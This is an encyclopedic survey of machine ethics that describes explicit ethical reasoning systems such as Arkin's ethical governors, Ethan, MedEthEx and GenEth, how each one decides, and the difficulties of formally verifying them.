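# Computational ethical reasoning systems in machine ethics and how they are verified

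## What machine ethics tries to build

Machine ethics is the research field that tries to build machines that can reason about right and wrong when choosing an action. Some researchers call it machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) places it within the wider ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), as the part that brings moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making. In this literature, an agent is any program or robot that selects its own actions.

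Machine ethics concerns what machines themselves do, whereas much of AI ethics concerns what designers, companies and users ought to do with the technology. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) similarly distinguishes machine ethics from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, explain the practical difference with two vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary one and is wholly responsible for using it properly. A Roomba moves around the room by itself, and supervising its every movement would remove the benefit of having it.

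Anderson and Anderson's other example is a reminder robot for an elderly woman, shown in a demonstration video. The robot could do little more than set and give reminders, yet it asked the woman to show her empty pillbox and then lectured her on taking her medication. A relative watched over the internet, and nothing in the video suggested that the woman knew. The robot also promised to tell her when her favourite programme was on, although nothing suggested that it could weigh a promise against a more important duty. Anderson and Anderson count these as failures to respect autonomy, possible violations of privacy and unexamined commitments, in a machine that most engineers would regard as harmless.

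The field took shape in the mid-2000s. In autumn 2005 the AAAI, an American society for AI research, held a symposium on machine ethics chaired by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen (AAAI, 2005). Judging by their titles, the papers included one on a robot that follows utilitarianism, a proposal to mechanise the logic of obligation, and a comparison of the two main ways of giving a machine a morality. In July and August 2006 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* ran a special issue on the subject, which included the article by Allen and colleagues and one by the philosopher James Moor, whose classification of ethical machines later authors still use.

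### Four kinds of ethical agent

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor's later restatement for general readers, begins with ethical impact agents, which are machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. For example, robot jockeys in Qatar reduce the exploitation of children as camel riders without needing any ethics built into them.

Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually as safety or security measures. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, so its designers make it check the customer's funds and often cap the daily withdrawal. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in various situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's only example was fictional, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. Anderson and Anderson report his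 comparison of an explicit ethical agent to a chess program, in which the agent would represent a situation, list the available actions and assess them by an ethical theory, much as the program represents the board, lists the legal moves and assesses them by how well they serve checkmate.

Full ethical agents also have the features that people usually attribute to themselves: consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor leaves open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent and recommends that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he also allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

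An explicit ethical reasoner represents ethical considerations and reasons about them when it chooses an action. It is harder to build and to trust than an implicit ethical agent, such as a well-designed cash machine. Dennis and Slavkovik argue in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that implicit agents are better where they suffice, because developers can evaluate the moral choices while they build the machine and give assurances about them. They argue that explicit reasoning becomes the only option when the setting is too unpredictable or complex for that.

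Part of their case is that driverless cars and care robots, unlike earlier machines, are both dangerous and close to people. Industrial robots have long been able to injure people, but they work in segregated spaces that only trained staff may enter. The machines that did share space with the public, such as pool cleaners, could not do much damage. Allen and colleagues add that hundreds of people in separate teams contribute components to a modern system, possibly without any of them fully understanding how the whole will respond to new inputs.

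Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, argue that important norms, in law as in ethics, are vague, sensitive to context, and depend on someone who can interpret them. Suppose breaking a traffic rule would greatly reduce a driverless car's risk of a serious accident. If its designers have removed rule-breaking from its options, the car cannot take the better action.

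The argument is sound but limited. A program that weighs safety against privacy can handle a combination of the two that its designers never pictured, but it cannot weigh a consideration that nobody gave it the means to recognise. Moor regards computers' lack of common-sense knowledge as probably the most serious objection to the whole project, and expects explicit reasoners to do well enough only in a limited set of situations. According to Anderson and Anderson's summary of her view, Susan Leigh Anderson would keep autonomous machines out of domains where the correct behaviour is controversial, and would start with programs that only advise people.

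Researchers also disagree about which existing systems count as explicit. Dyrkolbotn and his co-authors add the condition that an agent is explicitly ethical only if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. They imagine a robotic floor cleaner and a toddler near a staircase. If the manufacturer can prove that the robot never pushes the child down the stairs, the robot is implicitly ethical, however elaborate its program. By this standard, they class two of the best-known systems in the field, the ethical governor and Ethan, as implicit. Dennis and Slavkovik class both as explicit in another 2018 paper, which shares an author with the first.

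The disagreement is mostly about how to define "explicit reasoner", but it matters for verification. Under the stricter definition, a machine with fully guaranteed behaviour could never be an explicit reasoner. The broader definition fits the work on verification because it depends on what the program represents and reasons about, so researchers can sensibly try to prove things about explicit reasoners.

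### Where the ethics comes from

In a top-down approach, the designers supply the moral content by choosing an ethical theory or a set of rules and writing a decision procedure around it. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) say the main advantage is that the theory stays fixed, so engineers can examine the system before anyone uses it. The approach shares drawbacks with other rule-based AI. General principles are abstract, so someone must choose one narrow interpretation of each term, and programmers must write in all common-sense knowledge by hand. Designers who rely on a single theory also assume that it never gives conflicting instructions.

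In a bottom-up approach, the machine receives examples of good and bad choices and learns a procedure for judging unfamiliar cases. Charisi and colleagues doubt that this spares designers the choice of a moral theory, since somebody still has to decide which features of the data the machine uses. A designer who records the consequences of actions but not the motives has already come close to choosing one. Learned procedures are also hard to certify, because engineers often cannot tell why the machine arrived at a particular solution or whether it will always find one.

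"Hybrid" has two meanings in this literature. Wallach and Allen, who introduced the terms top-down and bottom-up, use it for an agent that starts with rules or values and then modifies them. Charisi and colleagues use it for a system that combines rule-based components with learned ones. They suggest, for example, that a fixed policy could govern decisions that might lead to a person's death, while the machine learns its owner's preferences for decisions that affect the owner's autonomy. In 2017 they knew of no implemented system of this kind.

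The theories themselves come from ordinary moral philosophy, and the systems draw on four ideas in particular.

In utilitarianism, the right action is the one that brings about the most good after subtracting the bad. This calculation suits a computer well if somebody can put numbers on the outcomes.

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, held that no single absolute principle covers all of morality. He proposed a list of prima facie duties, among them keeping promises, making amends, avoiding injury to others and acting justly. Each duty holds unless a weightier one overrides it in a given situation. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is weightier, so designers who use his theory have to find one.

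Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative requires an agent to act only on maxims (personal rules of action) that everyone could follow. A second formulation forbids treating people merely as means to someone else's ends. Both concern the reasons for an action as well as its results, so a program that applies them must represent the action's purpose.

The principle of double effect sometimes permits harm as a side effect of a good act, but never as the aim of the act or the means to its good effect. The usual illustration is a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. A driver who steers it onto a branch line, where it kills one person, causes that death as a side effect of saving the five. Someone who pushes a bystander off a bridge to stop the trolley uses the harm to the bystander as the means of saving them. One person is harmed and five are saved in both cases, so a program that only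 adds up utilities cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Six systems and the structure most of them share

Few people have built explicit ethical reasoners. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) discusses four systems or families of systems: ethical governors, GenEth, ethical consequence engines and Ethan. Dennis and Slavkovik add HERA, the hybrid ethical reasoning agent, and DCEC, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. All six are research systems and are little used outside the laboratory.

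| System | Typical setting | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Autonomous weapons; later, conversations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers | In the weapons version, vetoes an action that violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled |
| GenEth | Dilemmas in healthcare | Compares two actions on each ethical feature and applies a principle learned from ethicists' judgments |
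| Ethical consequence engine | Small robots that may have to keep someone out of danger | Simulates possible actions and picks the one whose outcome scores best |
| Ethan | Unmanned aircraft in emergencies | Ranks plans by the ethical principles they violate and picks the least bad |
| HERA | Dilemmas for social robots | Models what each action brings about and tests the model against a chosen ethical theory |
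| DCEC | A robot that guards a prisoner of war | Derives from formal rules what the robot must, may or must not do |

In the row on GenEth, an ethical feature is an aspect of a situation that matters morally, such as harm to a person or loss of privacy. Other authors use "concerns", "constraints" or "principles" to mean much the same. Ethan is also a BDI agent, a program that computes its choices from explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the courses of action it has committed to). Because these are separate items in the program, a person can check which belief or goal led to a choice.

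Most of these systems divide the work in the same way. An underlying controller, such as a route planner or a targeting system, proposes one or more actions. Evidential reasoning then turns sensor data or predictions into statements that an ethical reasoner can use, such as "this flight path ends in a collision with people". The ethical reasoner uses these statements to veto, rank or select the proposed actions.

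Some systems fit this pattern less closely than others. According to Dennis and Fisher, only the governors' designers explicitly describe separate stages for gathering evidence and judging it. GenEth and Ethan assume that their information is already in logical or numerical form, and the consequence engines get theirs from a simulator. Selmer Bringsjord's group, which developed DCEC, wants ethical reasoning at the level of the operating system, below all the other modules. They worry that a module for self-defence and a module for managing detainees may each be acceptable alone but conflict when a prisoner attacks the robot.

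If every proposal is bad, a component that only judges proposals can do no better than refuse them all or choose the least bad. Dennis and Fisher therefore want ethical reasoners that can also suggest actions. But separating the judging of actions from the proposing of them lets engineers study the ethical component on its own and try to prove that it works as intended.

In software engineering, a specification is a precise statement of what a system must do. Verification establishes that the system meets its specification, and validation establishes that the specification is right for the people the system serves. Suppose a care robot's specification forbids it to enter the bathroom without permission. Verification would show that the robot never does so. Validation would involve asking the residents whether they want that rule to hold when one of them has fallen and cannot answer.

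One way to verify a robot is to test it in many situations. Formal verification goes further, using mathematical proof or an exhaustive check of a formal model or program. In model checking, software automatically checks whether a logical property holds in every possible run of the model or program. A theorem prover is software that derives conclusions from axioms by formal rules, or checks such derivations. HERA and DCEC also use techniques of this kind to make the ethical decision itself. Dennis and Slavkovik accept that the process makes such reasoning correct, at least for simple models and formulas, but in DCEC's case only if the concepts people supply capture the values of the community concerned.

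Any proof about the ethical component alone depends on the description of the situation that the component receives. A model checker can show that the component always follows a given code of ethics on the information it has. But if the evidential reasoning has mistaken a person for empty ground, that person is still in danger even though the proof holds. In their case studies, the builders of these systems mostly supplied the descriptions by hand or relied on very simple mechanisms. Ronald Arkin and his colleagues, who designed the first governor, explicitly said they were making a major assumption that a machine could tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of war. Dennis and Slavkovik find similar assumptions throughout the literature, though they are seldom stated.

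## Systems that filter or rank proposed actions: ethical governors and Ethan

Ethical governors and Ethan both rely on another program to propose the machine's possible actions. Arkin's original governor blocks a proposed action that breaks a moral rule, whereas Ethan compares the action with the alternatives and allows it if every alternative is worse.

### Arkin's governor for autonomous weapons

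Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the ethical governor for military robots that select and attack targets. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons, and every command to use lethal force has to pass through it.

When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first gathers evidence by turning sensor readings, target information and mission data into short logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility". The perception software gives each identification a degree of certainty, which must meet a threshold for the mission.

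The governor then tests these statements against its constraints. Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, with a formula for when it applies. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may fire, and prohibitions come from either those rules or the laws of war.

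The governor vetoes an attack if any prohibition applies. If none applies, it still vetoes the attack unless at least one obligation requires it, so it blocks even a lawful attack that the orders don't call for.

If an attack passes both tests, a program then tries to reduce its collateral damage. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any position that would break a prohibition and picks the remaining position with the lowest estimated casualties and structural damage.

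The acceptable amount of collateral damage depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. If the damage from the best position exceeds the limit, the program tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the governor vetoes the attack. These limits were hypothetical values that Arkin's group chose for a demonstration.

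The demonstration used a simulated uncrewed aircraft whose controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor vetoed the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and the orders required an attack on convoys. The program found a position from which a bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor allowed the attack because the targets in that area were at level 2.

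The design therefore combines two kinds of moral theory. Its prohibitions are absolute, so no military advantage can justify hitting the hospital. Within those limits, the governor adds up casualties much as a utilitarian would. Arkin's group based this stage on the philosopher Michael Walzer's revision of the principle of double effect, under which soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they cause to civilians.

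All of this depends on the machine identifying its targets correctly, which the designers assume it does. The certainty threshold offers some protection against doubtful identifications, but none against wrong identifications made with high certainty. If the perception software classifies a school bus as a military vehicle with high certainty, the governor may find no prohibition that applies.

Dennis and Slavkovik raise a different objection, that the governor's reasoning has no basis in a formal logical theory. Its constraints are logic-like formulas that a small interpreter evaluates, but the designers devised their own procedure for combining prohibitions and obligations instead of taking one from deontic logic or using a theorem prover. The way the governor reaches a conclusion therefore doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is correct. Arkin's group did say that a more sophisticated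 reasoning engine could replace the interpreter.

### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin later adapted the design for healthcare. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, so their faces no longer show what they feel. Caregivers may then misread them, which can harm the relationship and the quality of care. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a robot that would monitor therapy sessions and intervene when someone's dignity is at risk.

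This governor monitors two people, whereas the original monitored a machine, and most of the time it should do nothing. The original only had to permit or block firing, and a set of constraints was enough. The new one has to choose between interventions, so Shim and Arkin replaced the constraints with if-then rules, each of which triggers its own response.

The robot's six rules for a session between a patient and a caregiver come from clinical manuals and related literature. Four are prohibitions: the patient should not yell, use foul language, interrupt the caregiver or withdraw into silence. The two obligations are that the patient stays until the end of the session and that both people remain safe. Each rule has a test that the robot can carry out. To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes and reacts if the voice stays a certain margin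 above that average for long enough. To detect interruptions, it looks for overlapping speech but ignores remarks like "uh-huh". A pressure sensor in the seat shows whether the patient has left, with a delay so that a change of posture does not count.

Shim and Arkin chose these six rules partly because a robot could detect violations systematically, and said that more could be added. Five of the rules concern only the patient's behaviour, although the aim is to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver. A caregiver who belittles a patient breaks none of the rules, unless somebody has listed belittling as a safety risk.

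The group later built the governor into a humanoid robot and recorded it intervening in simulated situations. According to the project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the researchers showed the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewed them about whether the robot had responded appropriately. The interviews gave the researchers feedback for improving the rules and the robot's behaviour. Such a study can show whether older people consider the interventions acceptable, but not whether the robot would recognise a real conflict or whether patients would receive better care.

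Pettinati and Arkin later developed a model that checks for problems in the relationship itself, including the stigma that caregivers sometimes attach to an expressionless face. The robot then chooses an intervention for the problem with the highest priority.

### Governors with several evidential reasoners

A robot in someone's home may have to consider safety, privacy and autonomy together, and each needs a different kind of evidence. A simulation of people's movements can predict a collision but is little use for detecting a threat to someone's autonomy. In a 2018 paper, Dennis and Fisher therefore proposed a separate evidential reasoner for each ethical feature, with an arbiter to decide between them.

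In 2021 Rafael Cardoso's group described a general-purpose governor of this kind, built from several BDI agents. Each evidential reasoner recommends an action, the arbiter chooses one, and another agent carries it out. Developers write the reasoners for their own application and can also change how the arbiter decides.

The group's first test was a simulation in which a robot accompanies a person around a grid with radioactive squares. The safety reasoner favours staying close enough to warn the person. The autonomy reasoner favours keeping away, especially once the robot has been next to the person for more than three steps in a row, when the program treats the person as annoyed. The arbiter multiplies each recommendation's score by a weight for the reasoner that made it, then chooses the recommendation with the highest result.

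The group ran the simulation for 200 steps with each set of weights. When autonomy had more weight, the person walked into radiation more often. When safety had more weight, the person was annoyed more often but did not walk into radiation any less often, because the warnings already scored high enough to be chosen.

The second test used a smart home that detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Reasoners for safety, the law, privacy and reliability each proposed one action and marked it yes, no or maybe. The arbiter in this version forwards every action marked yes and uses its ranking of the reasoners only if no action is marked yes. Safety ranked first and privacy third, but in the sample run only the privacy reasoner marked its action yes, so the system selected a warning to the teenager and not the parents. A developer who ranks safety first might not expect the ranking to be ignored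 whenever any reasoner marks its action yes.

A governor needs as input the action another program proposes, but not how that program chose it. Developers can therefore also place a governor over a component they cannot easily inspect, such as a neural network.

### Ethan: choosing the least bad plan

Ethan's designers wanted to help regulators decide whether an uncrewed aircraft is fit to fly. The Rules of the Air tell pilots, for example, to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, and engineers can check that a program follows these rules. But people expect a human pilot to break them when lives depend on it. In their 2013 paper *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues set out to give an aircraft's software a similar ability.

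Ethan is a language for programming BDI agents. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that programmers wrote in advance. Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical and already verified against the Rules of the Air. The agent reasons about ethics only when no such plan applies or when one it tried has failed.

The agent then sends its goal and a list of relevant ethical concerns to a separate planner, which returns possible plans, each labelled with the concerns it might violate. The agent carries out the most ethical plan and, if that plan fails, tries the next most ethical. The agent ranks the plans itself because the designers preferred to keep its ethical policy private, and it would have had to reveal that policy for the planner to rank them.

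Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions behind this policy in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They write an ethical principle as Eφ, where φ is a logical statement such as "no person comes to harm". Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or allow it to become false, so the principle covers failures to act as well as actions.

An ethical policy is a pair ⟨E, ⋗⟩, where E is a finite set of ethical principles and ⋗ orders them. Eφ₁ ⋗ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no worse than violating φ₂. The order is total, so the agent can compare any two principles, though they may be equally serious. Every policy also includes an empty principle that no plan can violate, so that a plan with no violations always ranks above one with violations.

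Whether an action violates an abstract principle depends on the situation. Moving ten metres to the left could injure someone while the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The 2013 version therefore lists the concrete outcomes that would violate a principle in each phase of flight. It gives each outcome a numerical rank, with higher numbers for graver violations.

To compare two plans, the agent starts at the gravest rank and counts the violations in each. If the counts are equal, it goes down to the next rank, and it continues until they differ. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is the more ethical one. In symbols, let nₖ(p) be the number of concerns of rank k that plan p violates. Plan p is more ethical than plan q if there is a rank i such that

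nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q), and nₖ(p) = nₖ(q) for every k > i.

If the counts are equal at every rank, the plans are equally ethical. The original definition splits this rule into two clauses, and the first contains an evident misprint, but the worked examples fit the rule as given here.

Dennis and colleagues based their examples on conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one example, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right-hand side. The ranks, from least to most serious, are 1 for damage to the aircraft, 2 for hitting airport equipment, 3 for hitting people and 4 for hitting a manned aircraft. Turning left risks violations at ranks 1 and 2, turning right at ranks 1 and 3, and continuing straight on at rank 4 alone.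 The agent turns left because it considers the severity of violations before their number, even though going straight on would violate fewer concerns.

The program listing for this example reverses the ranks, giving 4 to damage to the aircraft itself and 1 to hitting a manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. If the same rule were applied to the listed ranks, the agent would send the aircraft straight towards the manned one while following its policy perfectly.

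In another example, an aircraft keeps approaching head-on after the agent has turned right as the rules require. The planner offers a left turn, which breaks a rule of the air (rank 2). When the intruder matches that turn as well, the agent must choose between an emergency landing and a return to base. Both risk a collision with an aircraft (rank 4), but the landing also risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3), so the agent returns to base.

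According to Dennis and Slavkovik, Ethan's ethics come from Ross's prima facie duties. All the principles apply at the same time, and a graver one can override a less grave one. Ethan's designers rank the principles by gravity in advance for each context.

### Choosing a place to land

In the emergency landing example, an aircraft is running out of fuel and has up to four places to land. Dennis and Fisher give it four principles, from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft and do not damage property. The 2013 version had three of these landing sites and a more detailed set of concerns.

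| Landing site | Violations under the four principles | Violations in the 2013 version, with ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | Not among the options |
| Empty public road | Property | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with overhead power lines | Property | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people in it | People | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |

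If all four sites are available, the aircraft lands in the empty field, which violates nothing. If that field is unavailable, the road and the field with power lines tie under the four principles, because each violates only the property principle. The 2013 ranks break the tie. Both sites risk damage to critical infrastructure, but the field with power lines also risks a collision with objects on the ground, so the aircraft lands on the road.

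If the road is unavailable too, the aircraft lands in the field with power lines. It lands in the field with people only if no other site is available. Dennis and Fisher used model checking to confirm that the program's choices follow the intended order for any combination of the four sites.

A governor that absolutely prohibited harm to people would veto the last of these landings. Ethan has no veto, which is reasonable for an aircraft that will soon come down somewhere whatever its software does. The lack of a veto would be a serious fault in an autonomous weapon, which can usually hold its fire.

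### What the ranking leaves out

Under Ethan's rule, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a single graver one. With the four principles above, the aircraft would cut off a town's electricity rather than risk a minor injury to one person. Ethan also doesn't account for how badly a plan violates a concern or how many people it affects. A field with one person in it and a field with fifty would both carry the label "people", and the agent would rank them as equally bad.

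Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, and they regard their plan order as sufficient for a prototype. A short, strict order helps with certification because a regulator can read it and know what the aircraft will sacrifice first. But almost any emergency landing carries some risk to people. If the planner labelled every such risk, nearly all plans would violate the gravest principle, and the choice between them would depend on the lesser principles. Somebody therefore has to choose a level below which a risk to people does not count. The order does not show this choice, which may matter as much as the order itself.

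Dennis and Fisher suggested in 2018 that an arbiter could be given the severity and certainty of each effect and the number of people it affects, but they left open how the arbiter should use this information. The weighted arbiter in the radiation simulation is one possibility, since it can let a strong recommendation about a lesser concern outweigh a weak one about a greater concern. Designers have to choose the weights, which in that simulation affected how much radiation the person walked into.

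Ethan's ranking also assumes that the aircraft is in one context at a time and that its designers know all the contexts in advance. If two contexts overlap and each ranks a different harm just above damage to the aircraft, the agent has no information about which harm is worse. For unknown contexts, Dennis and colleagues suggested that a local software agent could give the aircraft information about which outcomes count as violations there. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues later proposed a reasoning cycle that imports information about the context in logical form. Both proposals still require someone to supply the information and the agent to accept it as correct.

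The agent has to rely on the planner's labels in the same way. The 2013 prototype had no real planner, only a fixed set of plans and labels for each scenario. If a planner marks a road as empty and a car then turns onto it, the agent will still prefer the road to the power lines. Ethan can detect that a plan has failed to achieve its goal, as when the intruder keeps approaching. But a plan can land the aircraft and still injure someone the planner overlooked. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) therefore claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

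The main published response separates the evidential reasoners from the arbiter, so that engineers can use different methods to verify the arbiter's decisions and to check the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that this architecture solves none of the problems by itself. Dennis and Slavkovik consider techniques for "ethical situation awareness" a key open area of research.

Arkin's governor has a partial remedy for bad proposals. When it vetoes an attack, it reports which constraint caused the veto so that the robot or its commander can make a new plan. Its collateral damage stage also searches for a less harmful way to carry out an attack. Ethan requests new plans only when it has none left to try. If the planner's only proposal is to land in the field with people in it, the aircraft lands there without requesting an alternative.

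Ethan has another gap because it relies on ordinary plans in normal conditions. In the brake failure example, the agent turns to its ethical policy because the programmers made the ordinary take-off plans conditional on working brakes. If they had not thought of brake failure, the agent would have used those plans at least until it detected that the plans were not working. Ethan is meant to handle unforeseen circumstances, but it still depends on its programmers to anticipate at least the signs that something is wrong.

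Dennis and Fisher reported in 2018 that researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory were working on an ethical component that would request more options when the available ones were not ethical enough.

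## GenEth: learning a principle from ethicists' judgments

GenEth, by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, derives a rule from judgments that ethicists already share about particular cases, whereas Ethan's designers ranked the possible harms themselves. The Andersons believe that ethicists often agree about such cases even where nobody has a general rule for weighing the duties involved.

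The project began with Jeremy, a program that applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would give each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) rejected this theory because it could justify killing one person to save five. They turned instead to Ross's prima facie duties. Ross's theory has no procedure for settling conflicts between duties, so they built MedEthEx to learn one.

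### MedEthEx and its four training cases

MedEthEx gives advice on a single medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

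Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting a refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not.

The team trained the program on four cases. Each set of three scores in the table gives nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column gives the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

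| Case | Better action | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2. A patient believes false rumours about a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | Accept | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, convinced that he has no cancer | Try again | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (2, 2, −2) |
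| 4. A depressed patient refuses simple surgery on a facial growth that has damaged his career and social life | Try again | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) |

MedEthEx learns from these differences by inductive logic programming, a machine-learning technique that finds logical rules for a relation from examples of where it does and does not hold. Here the relation is "this action is ethically preferable to that one". The four differences in the table are positive examples, and swapping the two actions in each case gives four negative ones. The learned rule must be complete, covering every positive example, and consistent, covering no negative example.

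Write ΔN, ΔB and ΔA for the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy between a first action and a second. The program learned that the first action is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. ΔA ≥ 3
2. ΔN ≥ −1, ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1
3. ΔN ≥ 1 and ΔA ≥ −2
4. ΔB ≥ 3 and ΔA ≥ −2

The published version also includes lower bounds of −4, which every possible case meets. Under this rule, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or give up a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues point out that the rule gives more weight to avoiding harm than to doing good, as Ross did, although nobody programmed that priority into it.

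Suppose another patient refuses a vaccine after a dirty wound because he has read a false story about it. The vaccine would prevent severe harm but would not otherwise improve his life. Trying again to persuade him scores (2, 0, −1) and accepting his refusal scores (−2, 0, 1). The difference in favour of trying again is (4, 0, −2), which meets condition 3. The reverse difference, (−4, 0, 2), meets no condition, so MedEthEx would recommend trying again. If the refusal were fully autonomous, accepting it would score 2 on autonomy. The difference in favour of accepting would then be (−4, 0, 3), which meets condition 1, so MedEthEx would recommend accepting the refusal.

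This dilemma has only 18 possible cases, with three levels of preventable harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal. The rule gives an answer for the 14 that the program had not seen. This is a good result for four examples, but nine of the 18 cases involve a fully autonomous refusal, and condition 1 gives the same answer for all nine.

A simpler program that multiplied each difference by a fixed positive weight and added up the results could not fit the training cases. If the weights for the three duties are n, b and a, case 3 requires n + b to be greater than a. But case 1 requires 3a to be greater than 4(n + b), which is possible only if a is greater than n + b.

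However, that conclusion depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 4 instead of 2, weights of 4, 6 and 9 would give the right answer in all four training cases. The duties may be easier to combine than the proof suggests, since the difficulty comes partly from the numbers the ethicist assigned.

MedEthEx leaves the final decision to the health worker. The user answers questions about the patient through an interface that converts the answers into scores, so a person has to recognise what matters in the situation. A team at the Technical University of Munich has built another medical adviser, which *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes as covering a range of dilemmas that arise in medical institutions.

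### From one dilemma to a general tool

The Andersons next applied the method to medication reminders. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that summarises research papers, their program EthEl used a learned principle to decide when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal was serious enough to justify contacting someone. In Scientific American, they later described a robot that used such a principle to decide how often to give reminders.

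Unlike MedEthEx, which started with a fixed list of duties, GenEth starts with none. Anderson and Anderson (2014) present it as a tool for any subject. An ethicist enters a case, names the ethical features of each action, gives the degree to which each feature is present or absent, and indicates the better action. The program infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the better action, and a duty to minimise it if it is present in the worse one.

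GenEth begins with a principle so general that every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the lower bounds on the differences until the principle no longer covers any negative example. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds an alternative set of bounds to cover it. These sets form the separate conditions in the principle.

The program also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist has judged them differently, no rule can fit both. If both judgments are right, the cases must differ in a way the scores do not record, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a wider range of scores.

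Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In one case the driver is speeding to a hospital, and the ethicist judges that the car should not intervene. In another, a bale of hay lies ahead and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if the driver brakes suddenly, so the car should take control. The hospital case introduced the features of speed and harm to people, and the hay bale case required a wider range of scores for harm and collisions. From six cases GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of the following holds:

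- it is better at keeping the car in its lane
- it is better at preventing a collision
- it is better at preventing harm to people
- it is better at keeping to the speed limit and no more than one point worse at preventing harm
- it is no more than one point worse on any of lane-keeping, the driver's autonomy, speed and preventing harm

These conditions give the right answer in all six training cases. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might have to do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

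### The elder-care robot

The Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz later used a learned principle to control a Nao, a small humanoid robot, as an assistant to an elderly person. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the project, which covered both a simulated and a real robot. The robot can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task.

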